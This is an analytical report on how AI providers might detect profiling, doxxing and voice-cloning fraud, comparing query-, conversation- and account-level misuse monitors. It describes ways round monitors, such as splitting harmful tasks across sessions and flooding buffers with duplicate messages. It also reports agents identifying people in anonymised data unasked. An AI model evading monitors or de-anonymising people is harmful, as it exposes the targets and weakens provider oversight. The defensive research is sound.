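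Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that people who once linked their accounts to their real names are probably easier to identify than people who have always been careful. Their harder tests had weaker results. In one, they tried to match people's posts in one film forum with their posts in others, and success depended heavily on how much a person had written. When they required 90% of matches to be correct, they found 3% of people who had discussed one film in both places and 48% of those who had discussed ten or more.

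The most recent of these studies, *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026), includes models from the second half of 2026. Wen and Li generated 822 interviews about work, each containing details from a real person's public record but not their name, and asked 15 model configurations to identify the interviewee. The best five each succeeded about 48% of the time, and two of those five used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without a provider monitoring their use. Three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the people without web search, using what they had learned in training.

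When a model's search results included the right person, the model identified that person 91% of the time. In a test on 143 interviews that at least one model had already solved, Wen and Li also told the models to protect the interviewees' privacy. Correct identifications fell from 75% to 22%, but in 37% of the responses that withheld a name, the model had already retrieved it. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview made no correct identifications under this instruction, yet its searches found the person in 62% of the interviews. Of all the responses that withheld a name, 58% still described the person by details such as occupation and institution, which a monitor could have noticed in the answer. The other 42% gave no details. In one of those cases, the model had retrieved eight pages naming the person, and only a monitor that also read the search results could have caught this.

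### Signals and their innocent explanations

The cases that AI providers have published suggest several signals of hostile profiling, but ordinary users produce all of them too. Providers publish little about innocent users, so the most likely explanation for each signal is a matter of judgement.

The attributes a user asks for are probably the most informative signal. Almost anyone with a professional interest in a person can use their employer, job title and qualifications, but far fewer people have a use for their home address, debts or children's names, and those people include stalkers and extortionists. Some details have an even narrower use. *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!* (Mireshghallah and Li, 2025) points out that research tools can find the names of people's pets, which are common answers to account security questions.

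Requests for family ties most often come from people researching their own families. A lender may need to know about debts, and someone mailing wedding invitations needs home addresses. A request for a sensitive attribute is therefore more suspicious when it doesn't fit the rest of the user's work. Asking for the names of a woman's brothers is ordinary in genealogy, but it needs an explanation when the user describes himself as a recruiter.

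A user may also obtain a sensitive attribute without asking for it. Chen and colleagues' system combined one volunteer's posts from cafés near work, weekend posts from another city and reviews of expensive restaurants. From these it correctly inferred a weekly commute, the location of the family home and a rough income, none of which appeared in any single source. A monitor that checked the user's wording for "address" or "salary" would have found nothing, so it needs to examine the answers as well.

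The choice of targets matters too. Recruiters choose people by skill and salespeople by purchasing power. A list of people who criticise a government, or of elderly people who live alone, has fewer harmless uses, though political scientists study dissidents and charities look for isolated pensioners to help them. A user who looks up only one person is most often preparing for a meeting, a job interview or a first date, but could also be obsessed with a former partner. In these cases, what the user wants to know and how long the interest lasts are better guides than the choice of person.

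Repeated templates are a much weaker signal. A user who requests the same eight fields for every person may be running a surveillance programme, but is far more likely to be filling in a spreadsheet. Almost all the requests from businesses that build products on a provider's model follow templates. A template is useful mainly because it lists the attributes the user wants in one place. If one column is headed "relatives abroad", the reviewer does not have to infer that interest from scattered questions.

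Bulk extraction means pulling names, addresses or other details out of large amounts of text. Anthropic has described criminals who harvested email addresses from organisations on the code-sharing site GitHub, and an operator who merged several stolen French datasets into a searchable service. Innocent bulk extraction is usually office work, such as moving a club's membership list from one program to another. The origin of the data distinguishes these cases better than its size. A file that contains strangers' bank details probably came from a breach, but a company investigating its own breach might have such a file, as might a reporter who had received a leak.

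Anyone researching a named person has to check that the Maria López on LinkedIn is the Maria López who spoke at a conference. Matching a person across platforms in this way is so common that it is almost useless as a signal of misuse. Linking a pseudonymous account to a real name is rarer and can do more damage. Doxxing is publishing someone's personal information so that others can harass them. People interviewed for *When Privacy Becomes a Weapon* (2026), a study of doxxing in mainland China, said that it usually drew on several sources. Old posts became dangerous once hostile readers could connect them to an identifiable person.

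A user who unmasks a pseudonym may be the victim of anonymous threats, a journalist verifying a source or a fraud team tracing a scam. People also audit themselves, and some of Chen and colleagues' volunteers used their own profiles to get websites to delete information about them.

Agents sometimes identify people in anonymised data without being asked. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on two sets of records, one anonymised and one with names, in which exactly one person could be linked. Claude 4.5 linked that person in 16 of 20 cases when the task was harmless analysis and nobody had requested an identification. GPT-5 did so in 19 of 20 when explicitly asked. A monitor that flags every answer containing a newly matched name will therefore flag some users who never requested a match. It would do better to compare the answer with the request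 and with what the user does next.

When an account moves from research to writing personas or messages, the change often reveals more than the research did. Most often, though, people research strangers because they intend to write to them. Salespeople personalise their emails, marketing staff invent "buyer personas" to represent typical customers, and companies hire security firms to send their employees imitation phishing messages. The activity is suspicious when the sender's claimed identity conflicts with the rest of the account's activity, as when one user writes as a bank one day and as a charity the next. But this signal comes late, as did APT42's request for a persona.

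### Why volume counts for less than it did

Software can count how many people an account has researched without judging anybody's motives, but that number is now weaker evidence of the resources behind the account than it used to be. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025), a survey of privacy risks from language models, notes that profiling people from messy online text used to take considerable expertise and seemed too costly to do on a large scale. At the pace of Chen and colleagues' human experts, 200 profiles would take about 61 hours of skilled work. Their system, using GPT-4o, could produce the same number unattended in less than 18 hours, even one at a time, for at most $600, or $3 each.

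As profiling gets easier, the number of people an account profiles becomes a weaker signal of misuse, partly because more innocent accounts will have high counts. Chen and colleagues list headhunting firms that screen candidates automatically, as well as people who want to harass or defraud, among those with a motive for mass profiling. As such firms adopt profiling tools, a rule that flags any account with more than 100 profiles a week will mostly flag businesses.

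Second, a low number of profiles is less reassuring than it used to be. A man who wants to find his former wife needs only one profile, and he can get one with nearly 100 facts for the price of a coffee. The rule about 100 profiles would not flag him. How much the user learns about each person, and how private that information is, may be a better guide to danger than the number of people profiled.

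Counting messages is an even worse measure than counting people. A user can give an agent a list of 200 names and a single instruction, and the agent will run thousands of searches. A recruiter who researches 12 candidates by hand may send more messages than that user.

The number of people an account has profiled does little to show that the account is hostile, but it helps a provider decide which accounts to review first. If two accounts look equally suspicious and one has profiled 200 people while the other has profiled two, the provider has good reason to review the one that profiled 200 sooner, because more people may need protection.

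### Three accounts with 200 profiles each

Suppose three accounts each compile 200 profiles in the same week. The first belongs to a recruiter whose client is opening an office and needs managers who handle payments to suppliers. The second belongs to a reporter investigating whether regional officials have steered public contracts to their relatives. The third belongs to a fraudster who plans to send companies false invoices and is looking for the same payment managers as the recruiter, so many names appear on both of their lists.

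| Signal | Recruiter | Reporter | Fraudster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of people | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Template | Same fields for everyone | Same fields for everyone | Same fields for everyone |
| Bulk extraction | Names from company websites | Names from public registers | Names from company websites |
| Choice of targets | Payment managers | Officials and contractors | Payment managers |
| Attributes sought | Career, software skills, work email | Relatives, property, debts | Job title, superior, suppliers, work email |
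| Matching across platforms | Confirms that two profiles are the same person | Also tries to unmask an anonymous account | Confirms that two profiles are the same person |
| Later messages | Job offers in the agency's name | Questions in the newspaper's name | Invoices in suppliers' names |

The three accounts don't differ in the number of people or the use of a template, and they hardly differ in bulk extraction. A monitor built on those signals would flag all three or none.

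Adding the attributes and the matching makes the result worse at first. If the monitor gives more weight to more intrusive questions, it ranks the reporter highest, because only the reporter asks about relatives and debts and tries to unmask someone. A reviewer would probably clear the reporter after seeing that the 200 people are public officials and their contractors, that the questions concern contracts, and that Anthropic, at least, exempts journalism. But to do so, the reviewer would have to read a journalist's unpublished investigation, and the fraudster would still be further down the queue.

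The recruiter and the fraudster are much harder to tell apart. Both want job titles and work email addresses for payment managers, but only the fraudster also asks who each manager reports to and which suppliers the company uses. Those details would help with fraud, because a false invoice is more convincing if it names a real supplier and the right boss. However, a salesperson for invoicing software might ask for the same details to learn who approves purchases and how many suppliers a company pays. The two extra questions justify a closer look at the account but not a ban.

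A reviewer can tell the recruiter from the fraudster by their messages. The recruiter writes on behalf of one agency, while the fraudster writes as a different supplier for each company and asks for payment into a new bank account. All three providers forbid this kind of deceptive impersonation. However, the fraudster already has the 200 profiles by then, and if they wrote the invoices without the model's help, the provider would never see this signal.

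A more patient fraudster could approach the managers as a recruiter and bring up payments only once they trusted him. Like the North Korean group UNC2970, he would then ask the same questions as a real recruiter, and his first message might look the same too. The provider would have to check whether the recruiting agency exists and whether the person using the account works there.

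## Telling preparation for voice cloning from ordinary audio work

The fraudster with 200 profiles planned to send invoices. He could also phone a payment manager in her boss's voice, but he would need a recording of the boss as well as a profile. The companies whose tools he would use routinely handle recordings for people who make podcasts, training videos and audiobooks, and each company would probably see only part of the scheme.

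### Which company sees which stage

Suppose the user who had a chatbot transcribe the finance director's talks plans to phone one of her staff using a clone of her voice. The table shows the steps of that work up to the call.

| Stage | Who is likely to see it | What they would see | A common innocent reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding recordings | A video site, a search engine or a chatbot that searches the web | A search for the director's talks | Preparing to interview her |
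| Cleaning and transcribing | A chatbot or transcription service, unless the user works offline | Files of one woman speaking | Publishing the conference proceedings |
| Uploading a sample | A voice service | A short clip and a name for the new voice | Narrating the firm's training videos |
| Making a test clip | The voice service | A sentence or two in her voice | Checking that the clone sounds right |
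| Producing the fraudulent audio | The voice service, and perhaps the chatbot that wrote the script | An instruction to make a payment | Teaching staff to recognise fraud |
| Making the call | A phone company and the victim | A call that seems to come from the director | The director really is calling |

An actor often first contacts a voice service by uploading a recording. By then the actor has chosen a victim and may have spent weeks on research that the service could not observe.

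Voice cloning can require very little audio work before the upload. Speechify, a company that sells text-to-speech and voice cloning, accepts samples of 5 to 60 seconds, according to the *Draft Complaint* (2026), in which the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, asks American authorities to act against the company. An actor who needs only five seconds of speech can take it from a single video and skip the transcripts. Higher-quality tools have required more audio. In 2024, a GZERO Media journalist had to upload at least ten minutes of material to clone his own voice with a professional tool from ElevenLabs, another voice company. An account that collects hours of one person's speech is therefore, if anything, more likely to belong to an audiobook producer than to an impostor.

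The chatbot provider may see only the research, and a request for a transcript looks the same whether the user cares about what the speaker said or how she sounds. A follow-up may show a shift in interest from her opinions to her way of talking, such as a question about her favourite phrases or how she greets her staff, but a new speechwriter would ask the same. Neither the chatbot provider nor the voice-cloning company can connect the research with the voice sample unless they share alerts.

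Test clips are nearly useless as a signal because everyone who clones a voice makes one. The final audio is much more informative because it gives the voice service both the voice and the words, but a call using it may follow within minutes. Speechify also sells a voice changer, which takes speech instead of typed text, so the service would have to transcribe the speech before it could judge what the cloned voice was saying.

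### Three Iranian writers

Anthropic's September 2026 report includes a case of "voice-cloning" with its chatbot, Claude. The report describes two linked units of Iranian paramilitary and domestic security agencies, code-named GTG-34007, and says Anthropic banned 16 accounts that they operated. A separate actor, working in the same place as one of the units, used Claude's custom skills, a feature for storing reusable instructions, to clone the voices of three Iranian writers for propaganda and to prepare narratives in advance for the Supreme Leader's succession.

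Anthropic describes the case in one sentence and doesn't say whether "voice" means the writers' speaking voices or their prose style, whether another company's tool produced any audio, or what first drew its attention to the actor. Prose style seems more likely, because the three were writers and Claude mainly produces text.

The same report describes a clearer case of copied style, GTG-84006, an operation that Anthropic links to an Iranian opposition group. An actor had Claude read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts to learn how he wrote, then pose as him in live political conversations with his contacts. As far as Anthropic knows, the contacts did not realize they weren't talking to him.

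A chatbot provider can see a user preparing to impersonate someone by having a model imitate their style. This would help with spoken fraud too, since listeners may notice if a cloned voice uses the wrong words. But authors often ask a model to imitate their old work, and ghostwriters do the same with their clients' work. The activist's case looks different because the model was talking to people who knew him, whereas a ghostwriter seldom needs to answer a client's friends in real time.

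### Official evidence on fraud by cloned voice

The FBI counted AI-related fraud separately for the first time in its report on 2025. According to PPC Land, it received 22,364 complaints that mentioned AI, with losses of more than $893 million. That is about 4% of the $20.9 billion that Americans reported losing to online crime that year.

Only a small part of the $893 million clearly involves cloned voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports losses of just over $5 million from "distress scams", in which scammers clone a relative's voice to beg for help. Businesses lost more than $30 million to schemes that used AI-written emails and voice cloning to impersonate executives and others, the kind of fraud the finance director's firm would face. That figure doesn't separate losses from emails and losses from voice cloning.

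The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. A grandmother who believes she spoke to her grandson has no reason to mention AI when she reports the loss. However, the size of any undercount is hard to estimate. iTnews points out that victims of investment scams lost $8.6 billion, of which only $632 million had a confirmed link to AI. It infers that most victims fail to recognise the technology, but the gap would also appear if most of those scams didn't use AI.

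In February 2026, National Trading Standards, which enforces consumer law in Britain, described a voice-cloning fraud in *Phone scams take sinister twist as victims' voices cloned*. Criminals phone people, often older people, with a "lifestyle survey" about their health, finances and personal details. They use what they collect to clone the victim's voice and make it appear that the victim has consented to direct debits. Businesses and banks accept the consent, and victims often don't notice the payments. The agency doesn't say how many people this has happened to.

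In the survey fraud, the criminals get their material by asking for it over the phone. They don't need to search for public recordings, so chatbot providers see no such search, and a retired person with no public recordings can still become a victim. The voice service would receive a clip of an elderly person on a telephone line, but a family that wants to preserve a grandfather's voice might submit the same kind of clip.

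Distress scams leave little time to intervene. Gary Schildhorn, a Philadelphia lawyer, told a Senate panel in 2023 about a tearful call from his "son", who said he had been in a car accident and was in jail. A man posing as the son's attorney then told Schildhorn to wire money, and Schildhorn was about to do so when his real son called, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

### What a voice service can check at upload

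The weakest check is a box the user ticks to confirm they have the right to clone the voice. It may deter people who hadn't thought about consent, and it gives the company a record of the false confirmation if the user lied, but an impostor can tick it as easily as anyone else.

A recorded consent statement requires more from the user. The service displays a sentence agreeing to the cloning, and the speaker reads it aloud. In a strict version, software transcribes the recording to check the wording, then compares the voice with the sample to check that both come from the same person. Someone who has only the finance director's old talks has no recording of her saying that sentence.

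The main weakness of a spoken consent statement is that someone could fake it with a voice clone from a less careful service. Callum Hood, head of research at the Center for Countering Digital Hate, told Michigan Public (2024) that vulnerable tools make all the others more vulnerable. He was discussing fake audio of politicians, but the point applies especially to consent statements, which are only as reliable as the least careful service on the market. Voice-cloning software that runs on a user's own computer creates the same weakness, and no company can impose stricter rules on it.

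Live matching requires the account holder to be the speaker. The user reads a prompt into a microphone, and software measures how closely the live voice resembles the sample. ElevenLabs says its version, voiceCAPTCHA, ensures that users of its high-fidelity tool can clone only their own voices. The prompt should be new each time, because a service that requires only a live recording will accept an old one played through a loudspeaker. Live matching blocks anyone who has permission to clone someone else's voice.

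ElevenLabs applies this check to its professional clones. It also makes "instant" clones, but its public voice library allows only professional clones that a human has verified (ElevenLabs, *Can I share an AI-generated voice in the Voice Library?*). That rule protects other customers from unverified voices but does little for the finance director, because an impostor doesn't want to share her voice.

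A failed match is useful information. An account that fails to match voice samples from five different people deserves a closer look, but one that fails twice with the same sample may belong to someone with a cold or a cheap microphone.

A service can also keep a list of people whose voices nobody may clone. It compares each sample with the voices on the list and blocks close matches. An earlier version of ElevenLabs' *What are No-Go Voices?* described a safeguard for political figures, including those in American and British elections. The current version extends this to prominent public figures, and ElevenLabs says it is working to add other languages. Biometric Update reported in 2025 that the list included hundreds of people.

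Such a list doesn't protect private individuals. The finance director isn't on it, and neither are Schildhorn's son or the pensioners who answered the lifestyle survey. To include them, the company would have to store biometric voice data from millions of people, most of whom have never heard of the company.

Payment and identity checks can help identify the person uploading a voice, but they don't establish whose voice it is. They may not reveal much about the uploader either. Biometric Update put the price of a clone at ElevenLabs at $5, and criminals can pay with stolen cards, as Anthropic found with resellers who opened thousands of accounts to get round its restrictions. Payment records are more useful for connecting events, since they can show that one card has paid for clones of several unrelated people. They can also help the police after a fraud.

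### What independent testers found

In March 2025, the American non-profit Consumer Reports published an assessment of voice-cloning products from six companies: Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify. The researchers tried to clone an employee's voice from existing audio (IT Brew, 2025), roughly as an impostor would with a conference talk.

ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify asked users only to tick a box or make a similar declaration. Resemble AI required a live recording, but NBC Miami reports that the researchers got past this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript required a spoken consent statement, which was difficult to fake without a clone from another service. This was the best check on the voice, but Descript was also among the companies with the weakest checks on users. Claburn reports in The Register that Descript, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify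 opened an account for anyone who gave a name and an email address.

ElevenLabs replied that it screened customers, used voiceCAPTCHA and blocked the voices of public figures. All of these safeguards could have been in place without stopping the researchers, who had cloned an employee who wasn't a public figure and hadn't needed to pass a live voice match.

Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* notes that the assessment used a small sample and relied partly on companies' own reports, and that some companies didn't respond. The small sample matters less than it would in a survey, because one successful clone shows that a service will clone a voice for someone other than the speaker. It can't show how often impostors try or how many of them the company catches later. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* recommends that companies add a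 technical way to confirm the speaker's consent.

Sixteen months later, law students at UCLA tested Speechify again for the Consumer Federation of America's complaint. They opened free and paid accounts and cloned both a private person and a public figure who had not licensed his voice. They report that Speechify still required only an email address to open an account and a ticked box to confirm the right to use the voice. It displayed a script for the speaker to read but accepted a recording of different words, and users could skip the script by uploading a file.

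The students then typed in scripts from well-known scams. In one, a boss in a confidential meeting asks an employee to buy gift cards. In another, a frightened grandchild needs $5,000 for bail. Speechify's voices, including the cloned ones, read them all without a warning. The students also cloned Joe Biden's voice from a speech and had the clone repeat the message of a fraudulent 2024 robocall to New Hampshire voters. A voice cloned in Speechify's paid studio also worked in its free product, so monitoring only the studio would miss some of the clone's later output.

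The complaint comes from an advocacy group that wants the authorities to act, and its legal claims remain allegations. Its account of the tests is specific enough for anyone to check. It suggests that little of importance had changed at Speechify since 2025, apart from a script that doesn't verify anything. It doesn't cover whether the other five companies have improved. The complaint also cites $3.5 billion in American losses to impersonation scams in 2025, but that figure includes all such scams, most of which may not have needed a cloned voice.

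### Honest users who fail the checks

Stricter checks would stop more impostors, but also some of the people with the best reasons to clone a voice. The table assumes that each service applies the check properly.

| User and voice | Spoken consent statement | Live match with the account holder | Protected list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author cloning her own voice for an audiobook | Passes | Passes | Passes unless she is famous |
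| Dubbing studio cloning an actor under contract | Passes if the actor records it | Fails | Passes unless the actor is famous |
| Satirist cloning a politician | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Husband cloning a wife who can no longer speak | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Daughter cloning her dead father | Fails | Fails | Passes |
| Impostor cloning the finance director | Fails without a clone from elsewhere | Fails without a clone from elsewhere | Passes |

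A live match easily verifies an audiobook author's voice if she holds the account. If her publisher holds it, a consent statement works better, as it does for the dubbing actor. A dubbing studio may upload dozens of voices in a month, none of them the account holder's, so a rule that counts voices would flag the studio long before it flagged an impostor who needs only one voice. The service can check a studio's business registration and ask to see a contract.

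Satire fails every check because the politician hasn't agreed to it. A service could allow it only by judging whether the content is likely to deceive. A sketch in which a president sings about his breakfast is unlikely to deceive anyone, but that also depends on how the satirist presents the clip, which the voice service won't see. Blocking all clones of politicians' voices is simpler, but it also blocks some people who have permission. GZERO Media reports that AI helped the former Pakistani prime minister Imran Khan deliver a campaign address from prison. Someone in his position might be unable to read a prompt into an app, and might also be on the protected list.

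The husband, the daughter and the impostor get almost the same results and leave similar traces before the upload. The husband searches old videos for his wife's voice, removes the background noise and makes a test clip in which she greets the family. Speechify has marketed to such customers by inviting users to sample the voice of "a loved one". The Consumer Federation of America sees that line as encouragement to clone people without consent. It may be, but some of the people it appeals to are grieving.

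Someone who knows an illness will take away her speech can record a consent statement while she can still speak. When the speaker can no longer record one, a person at the service would need to review evidence such as a letter from a clinic or a death certificate. This review is slow and criminals forge documents, but few families need it more than once, and an impostor in a hurry would probably try another service.

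The sentences a user has the clone speak can separate these users better than the uploaded sample does. The husband's clone will speak many ordinary sentences over months. An impostor may need only a few, and the students' scripts suggest what to look for in them. The boss and the grandchild both ask for money quickly and give the listener a reason not to check. The boss can't take calls, and the grandchild begs her grandmother not to tell her parents. A request for money alone would be a poor signal, because a woman who speaks through a clone also has to ask people to pay bills.

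Even the full combination has innocent uses. A thriller's audiobook and dubbed versions may include a scene in which a kidnapped daughter pleads for a ransom and warns her father not to call the police. A monitor could take into account the hours of narration around the scene. The students would be harder to clear, because they used new accounts to clone a private person's voice and had cloned voices recite short scripts from real frauds. If Speechify had been monitoring for impostors, it should have flagged the students.

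## Choosing between request, conversation and account monitoring

A script in which a boss demands gift cards and can't take calls looks like fraud by itself, so a voice service could catch it by checking one request. The research on the finance director is harder to catch, because only someone who read the user's four requests together would have had reason to worry. A provider therefore has to decide how much of a user's activity its monitor should consider at once.

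Query-level monitoring evaluates each request and its answer in isolation. Conversation-level monitoring evaluates a request together with everything earlier in the same conversation, and account-level monitoring evaluates an account by its activity across conversations and over time. An account-level monitor has to be stateful, meaning it stores earlier activity and uses it to evaluate new activity.

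### Checking one request and its answer

The simplest monitor is a classifier that gives each request a risk score. If the score is above the provider's limit, the provider blocks the request or sends it to a slower, more careful check. Otherwise the model writes its answer, and the classifier scores that too before the user receives it. The provider can then discard the text. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard can do this job. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) describes them as classifiers that read a policy and label text as safe or unsafe.

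Such a classifier would let through all four requests about the finance director. When it scored the last one, about how her company approves payments, it would have no record of the other three. A better classifier would hardly help, because an unpaid supplier could type exactly the same question, and it would give both the same score.

### Rereading the conversation

A sequential monitor rereads the conversation after each new message and checks whether the tasks so far, taken together, suggest a harmful aim. In Pramod and colleagues' version, a language model rates the conversation several times on a scale from 1 to 10. The monitor averages the ratings and raises an alert the first time the average reaches a set level.

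Pramod and colleagues cite a 2025 sequential monitor by Chen and colleagues (not the group that built the profiling system) as a prominent example. Chen's group also made a test set called DecomposedHarm, which divides harmful tasks for AI agents into 3 to 13 innocent-looking requests, typically 7. Each task is labelled with the request at which the harm becomes achievable, and a monitor gets credit for an alert at or before that request. The group found that inserting unrelated harmless requests between the parts made the harm harder to recognise. Real conversations often change subject, so a monitor has to handle such interruptions even when nobody is trying to evade detection.

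The user asked the four questions about the finance director on four different days. If they had all been in one conversation, a sequential monitor would have had access to the whole pattern by the fourth question. But if each request opened a new conversation, the monitor would have no record of the earlier ones and would do no better than the classifier.

Rereading also takes more computing. A monitor that rereads a 40-message conversation after every message has to process 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 messages instead of 40. In practice the difference is smaller, because new messages are added at the end and the provider can reuse its computation for the earlier ones. A provider can also use two models. In Isak and Dressman's Constitutional Classifiers++ system, a light model reads each new message in the context of the conversation and passes some of them on to a heavier one.

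### Keeping a record of the account

An account may contain thousands of requests, so an account monitor usually works from a shorter record. Researchers have proposed several kinds, and the choice matters a great deal for detecting reconnaissance.

An account monitor can keep a buffer, a short list of the account's most suspicious requests. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built one that keeps up to 30 requests per user, described in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, a revised version of *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*. A classifier scores each request for harmfulness, and the 30 with the highest scores stay in the buffer, however old they are. A second model reads them, from most to least harmful, and labels the user harmful or benign. The system then refuses later requests from users labeled harmful. The researchers first tried keeping only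 the most recent requests, but a user who asked many ordinary questions soon pushed the suspicious ones out.

However, a buffer keeps the requests that look worst individually, and the four about the finance director look harmless. If the same user had asked which household chemicals are dangerous to mix, or how the robbery in a film would work in real life, those questions would rank higher. In a busy account, the second model might never receive the requests about the finance director.

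Isak and Dressman's monitor, Magnet, keeps an inventory for each account instead. Experts first list the components that each type of attack requires. A model then reads the answers in each conversation and marks which components the user has obtained. The account's inventory combines the marks from all its conversations. Suppose an attack has four components. If one conversation supplies the first and fourth, and another supplies the third and fourth, the account has three of the four. Magnet flags the account once it has a set share of the components.

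Magnet reads only the model's answers, not the user's requests, because anybody can claim to be a student writing an essay. Its marks are permanent, so harmless conversations can't dilute them. Its main limitation is that it can find only attacks that an expert has already broken down into components.

An inventory for impersonation fraud might list a target's career, colleagues, recorded speech and payment process. The user researching the finance director would have marks for all four, but so would many sales managers after a year or two, because marks never expire and may concern different people. A manager might have summarised one executive's career in January and transcribed another's talk in June. To detect reconnaissance, a provider would need a separate inventory for each person researched and an expiry date for old marks, neither of which Magnet has.

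The third kind of record is a layered summary. In hierarchical summarisation, a model summarises each conversation or series of actions in a few lines, then summarises those summaries into an overview of the account. A reviewer can start with the overview and open the lower layers only where something looks wrong. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues describe in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* how Anthropic uses this technique to monitor computer use, a capability it launched in October 2024 that lets Claude operate a computer. They call it early research with room for improvement. The method suits agents because an agent may take hundreds of small steps, such as opening a page or clicking a button, few of which mean anything alone.

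Summaries also suit reconnaissance better than a buffer does, because they can keep useful facts that no classifier would score as harmful, such as a user's request for the colleagues of a named finance director. But if the summary of Wednesday's conversation is only "did some business research", no higher layer can recover the name. The provider would therefore have to instruct the summarising model to keep the names of people and organisations, which would create a compact but sensitive list of everyone each user has looked into.

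An account monitor can also use records that don't contain the conversation. *Monitoring Misuse for Accountable 'Artificial Intelligence as a Service'* (2020) proposed that providers look for misuse in patterns of use, based on details such as the start time, internet address and size of each request. It treated these patterns as grounds for review, because they often indicate only possible misuse. The same caution applies to buffers, inventories and summaries.

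### Tests on tasks split into parts

Brown and colleagues tested whether a monitor can recognise harmful biology and cybersecurity questions after someone has split them into smaller ones. They measured success by AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false positive rate at every possible threshold. The AUC is the probability that the monitor gives a randomly chosen harmful example a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A monitor that guesses has an AUC of 0.5, and one that always ranks the pair correctly has an AUC of 1.

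A standard version of Llama Guard, judging one request at a time, reached an AUC of only 0.60. Tuning it on a fifth of the examples raised this to 0.76, and adding the buffer of up to 30 requests per user raised it to just 0.79. The buffer helped a larger model, Llama 3 70B, much more, raising its AUC from 0.71 to 0.86. A record of past requests seems to help only if the model is good enough to connect them.

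An AUC of 0.86 means that a randomly chosen innocent user looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen harmful one about one time in seven. The researchers found that many harmless requests in a harmful user's history still drove up false positives considerably. They created each simulated user by drawing between 10 and 400 requests at random, so the histories lack the habits and interruptions of real accounts. The detectors are also old by current standards.

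The test resembles reconnaissance in that the detector had to separate two sets of similar requests, much as a reviewer has to separate a fraudster from a recruiter. Both sets were parts of larger biology and cybersecurity questions. The harmless requests came from questions that leading models almost never refuse, and the harmful ones came from questions that a safe model would refuse if someone asked them whole. However, a request to research a finance director may not be part of any larger question that a safe model would refuse.

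Isak and Dressman's more recent comparison, from August 2026, tested three detectors, all using a newer model, on a balanced set of 336 attack and harmless scenarios. The detector that judged each conversation separately caught 44.6% of the attacks. One that read the account's 20 most suspicious messages caught 72%, and Magnet caught 75%. About 95% of each detector's flags were correct.

That precision would not survive on a real service, where attackers are rare. If half the scenarios were harmless, the published percentages imply about 3 false alarms in 168 for the conversation detector and 6 in 168 for Magnet. Applied to the earlier example of 10,000 accounts with 10 attackers among them, those rates would give the following results:

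| Detector | Attackers caught, of 10 | Innocent accounts flagged, of 9,990 |
|---|---|---|
| Each conversation separately | 4 or 5 | About 180 |
| Magnet's account inventory | 7 or 8 | About 360 |

The account monitor would find about three more attackers and flag about 180 more innocent people. The difference in false alarms comes from only three scenarios, so it may be due to chance, but it shows that higher recall could come with more wrongly flagged users.

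In the same comparison, the buffer's recall fell from 59% to 43% when a history contained many copies of the same messages, because duplicates filled its 20 places. Magnet's recall stayed between 62% and 73%, since a second copy of a component adds nothing to its inventory. A provider using a buffer should remove near-identical messages before ranking the rest.

One of Isak and Dressman's two attacks is a phishing campaign that begins with reconnaissance, but all eight points in their scoring are for the fake login page and the email. The results therefore show how well a monitor recognises phishing tools, not research on the victim.

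*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) comes a little closer to profiling. It compares three ways of using Claude Sonnet 4.6 to find attacks spread over many sessions with a company's AI agent: judging each session separately, reading the entire history at once, and reading a buffer of 50 messages. Most sessions held a single message, so the first method was close to query-level monitoring. For a harder set, Azarafrooz had another model reword the sessions that the first method had flagged.

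| What the model read | Attacks caught, original set (of 26) | Attacks caught, harder set (of 26) | False alarms on routine work (of 14) | False alarms on work that resembled an attack (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session separately | 26 | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| The entire history | 23 | 13 | 0 | 7 |
| A buffer of 50 messages | 25 | 19 | 0 | 3 |

The model did worse with the entire history than with the buffer, even though the history contains everything in the buffer. The longest history took up less than 15% of what the model can read at once, so the model had not run out of space. Azarafrooz concludes that the large amount of ordinary work hid the attack. A provider can't solve the problem simply by giving a long-context model an account's entire history.

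One of the 26 attacks consists of harmless-looking questions that together reveal how an organisation works. In both sets, the model missed this attack when it read the entire history and caught it when it read the buffer. That is encouraging, but the session-by-session method also caught it both times, so at least one of the questions must have looked wrong by itself. None of the questions in the finance director's case does. Azarafrooz warns that most of the differences between the methods could be due to chance, because there are so few scenarios and all of them are synthetic.

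Hierarchical summarisation has had at least one outside test. In *Measuring Harmfulness of Computer-Using Agents*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave agents openly malicious jobs, such as disabling a firewall, and asked other models to spot the misuse. The monitors were right 77% of the time on average. Summaries improved performance by up to 13%, but the researchers still considered the monitoring unreliable. Pramod and colleagues' best monitors recognised split tasks well, with an AUC of 0.95, but often raised alerts at the wrong moment.

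These experiments support the general claim that a record of earlier activity helps when a task is spread out. None of them tested a monitor on people compiling profiles of real individuals or preparing to clone a voice, so a provider can't use them to estimate how many recruiters an account monitor would flag for each fraudster it found.

### Three operations that were hard to see in single requests

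Anthropic's September 2026 report describes GTG-30006, an Iranian actor who used free accounts to develop malware and phishing pages aimed at people in Iran. Checks on single requests worked well at first, with Claude refusing nine out of ten direct requests that were malicious on their face. When the actor divided the work into smaller tasks across later sessions, Anthropic's safeguards performed less consistently. The company doesn't give a refusal rate for the smaller tasks, so outsiders can't tell how large the drop was.

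The refusals were useful evidence. A request for a login page usually comes from a web developer, but it is more suspicious from someone who has just been refused malware. An account monitor can take the earlier refusal into account, which a query-level check cannot do. In this case, though, the accounts belonged to 16 organisations with one user each, so a provider would first have had to link them.

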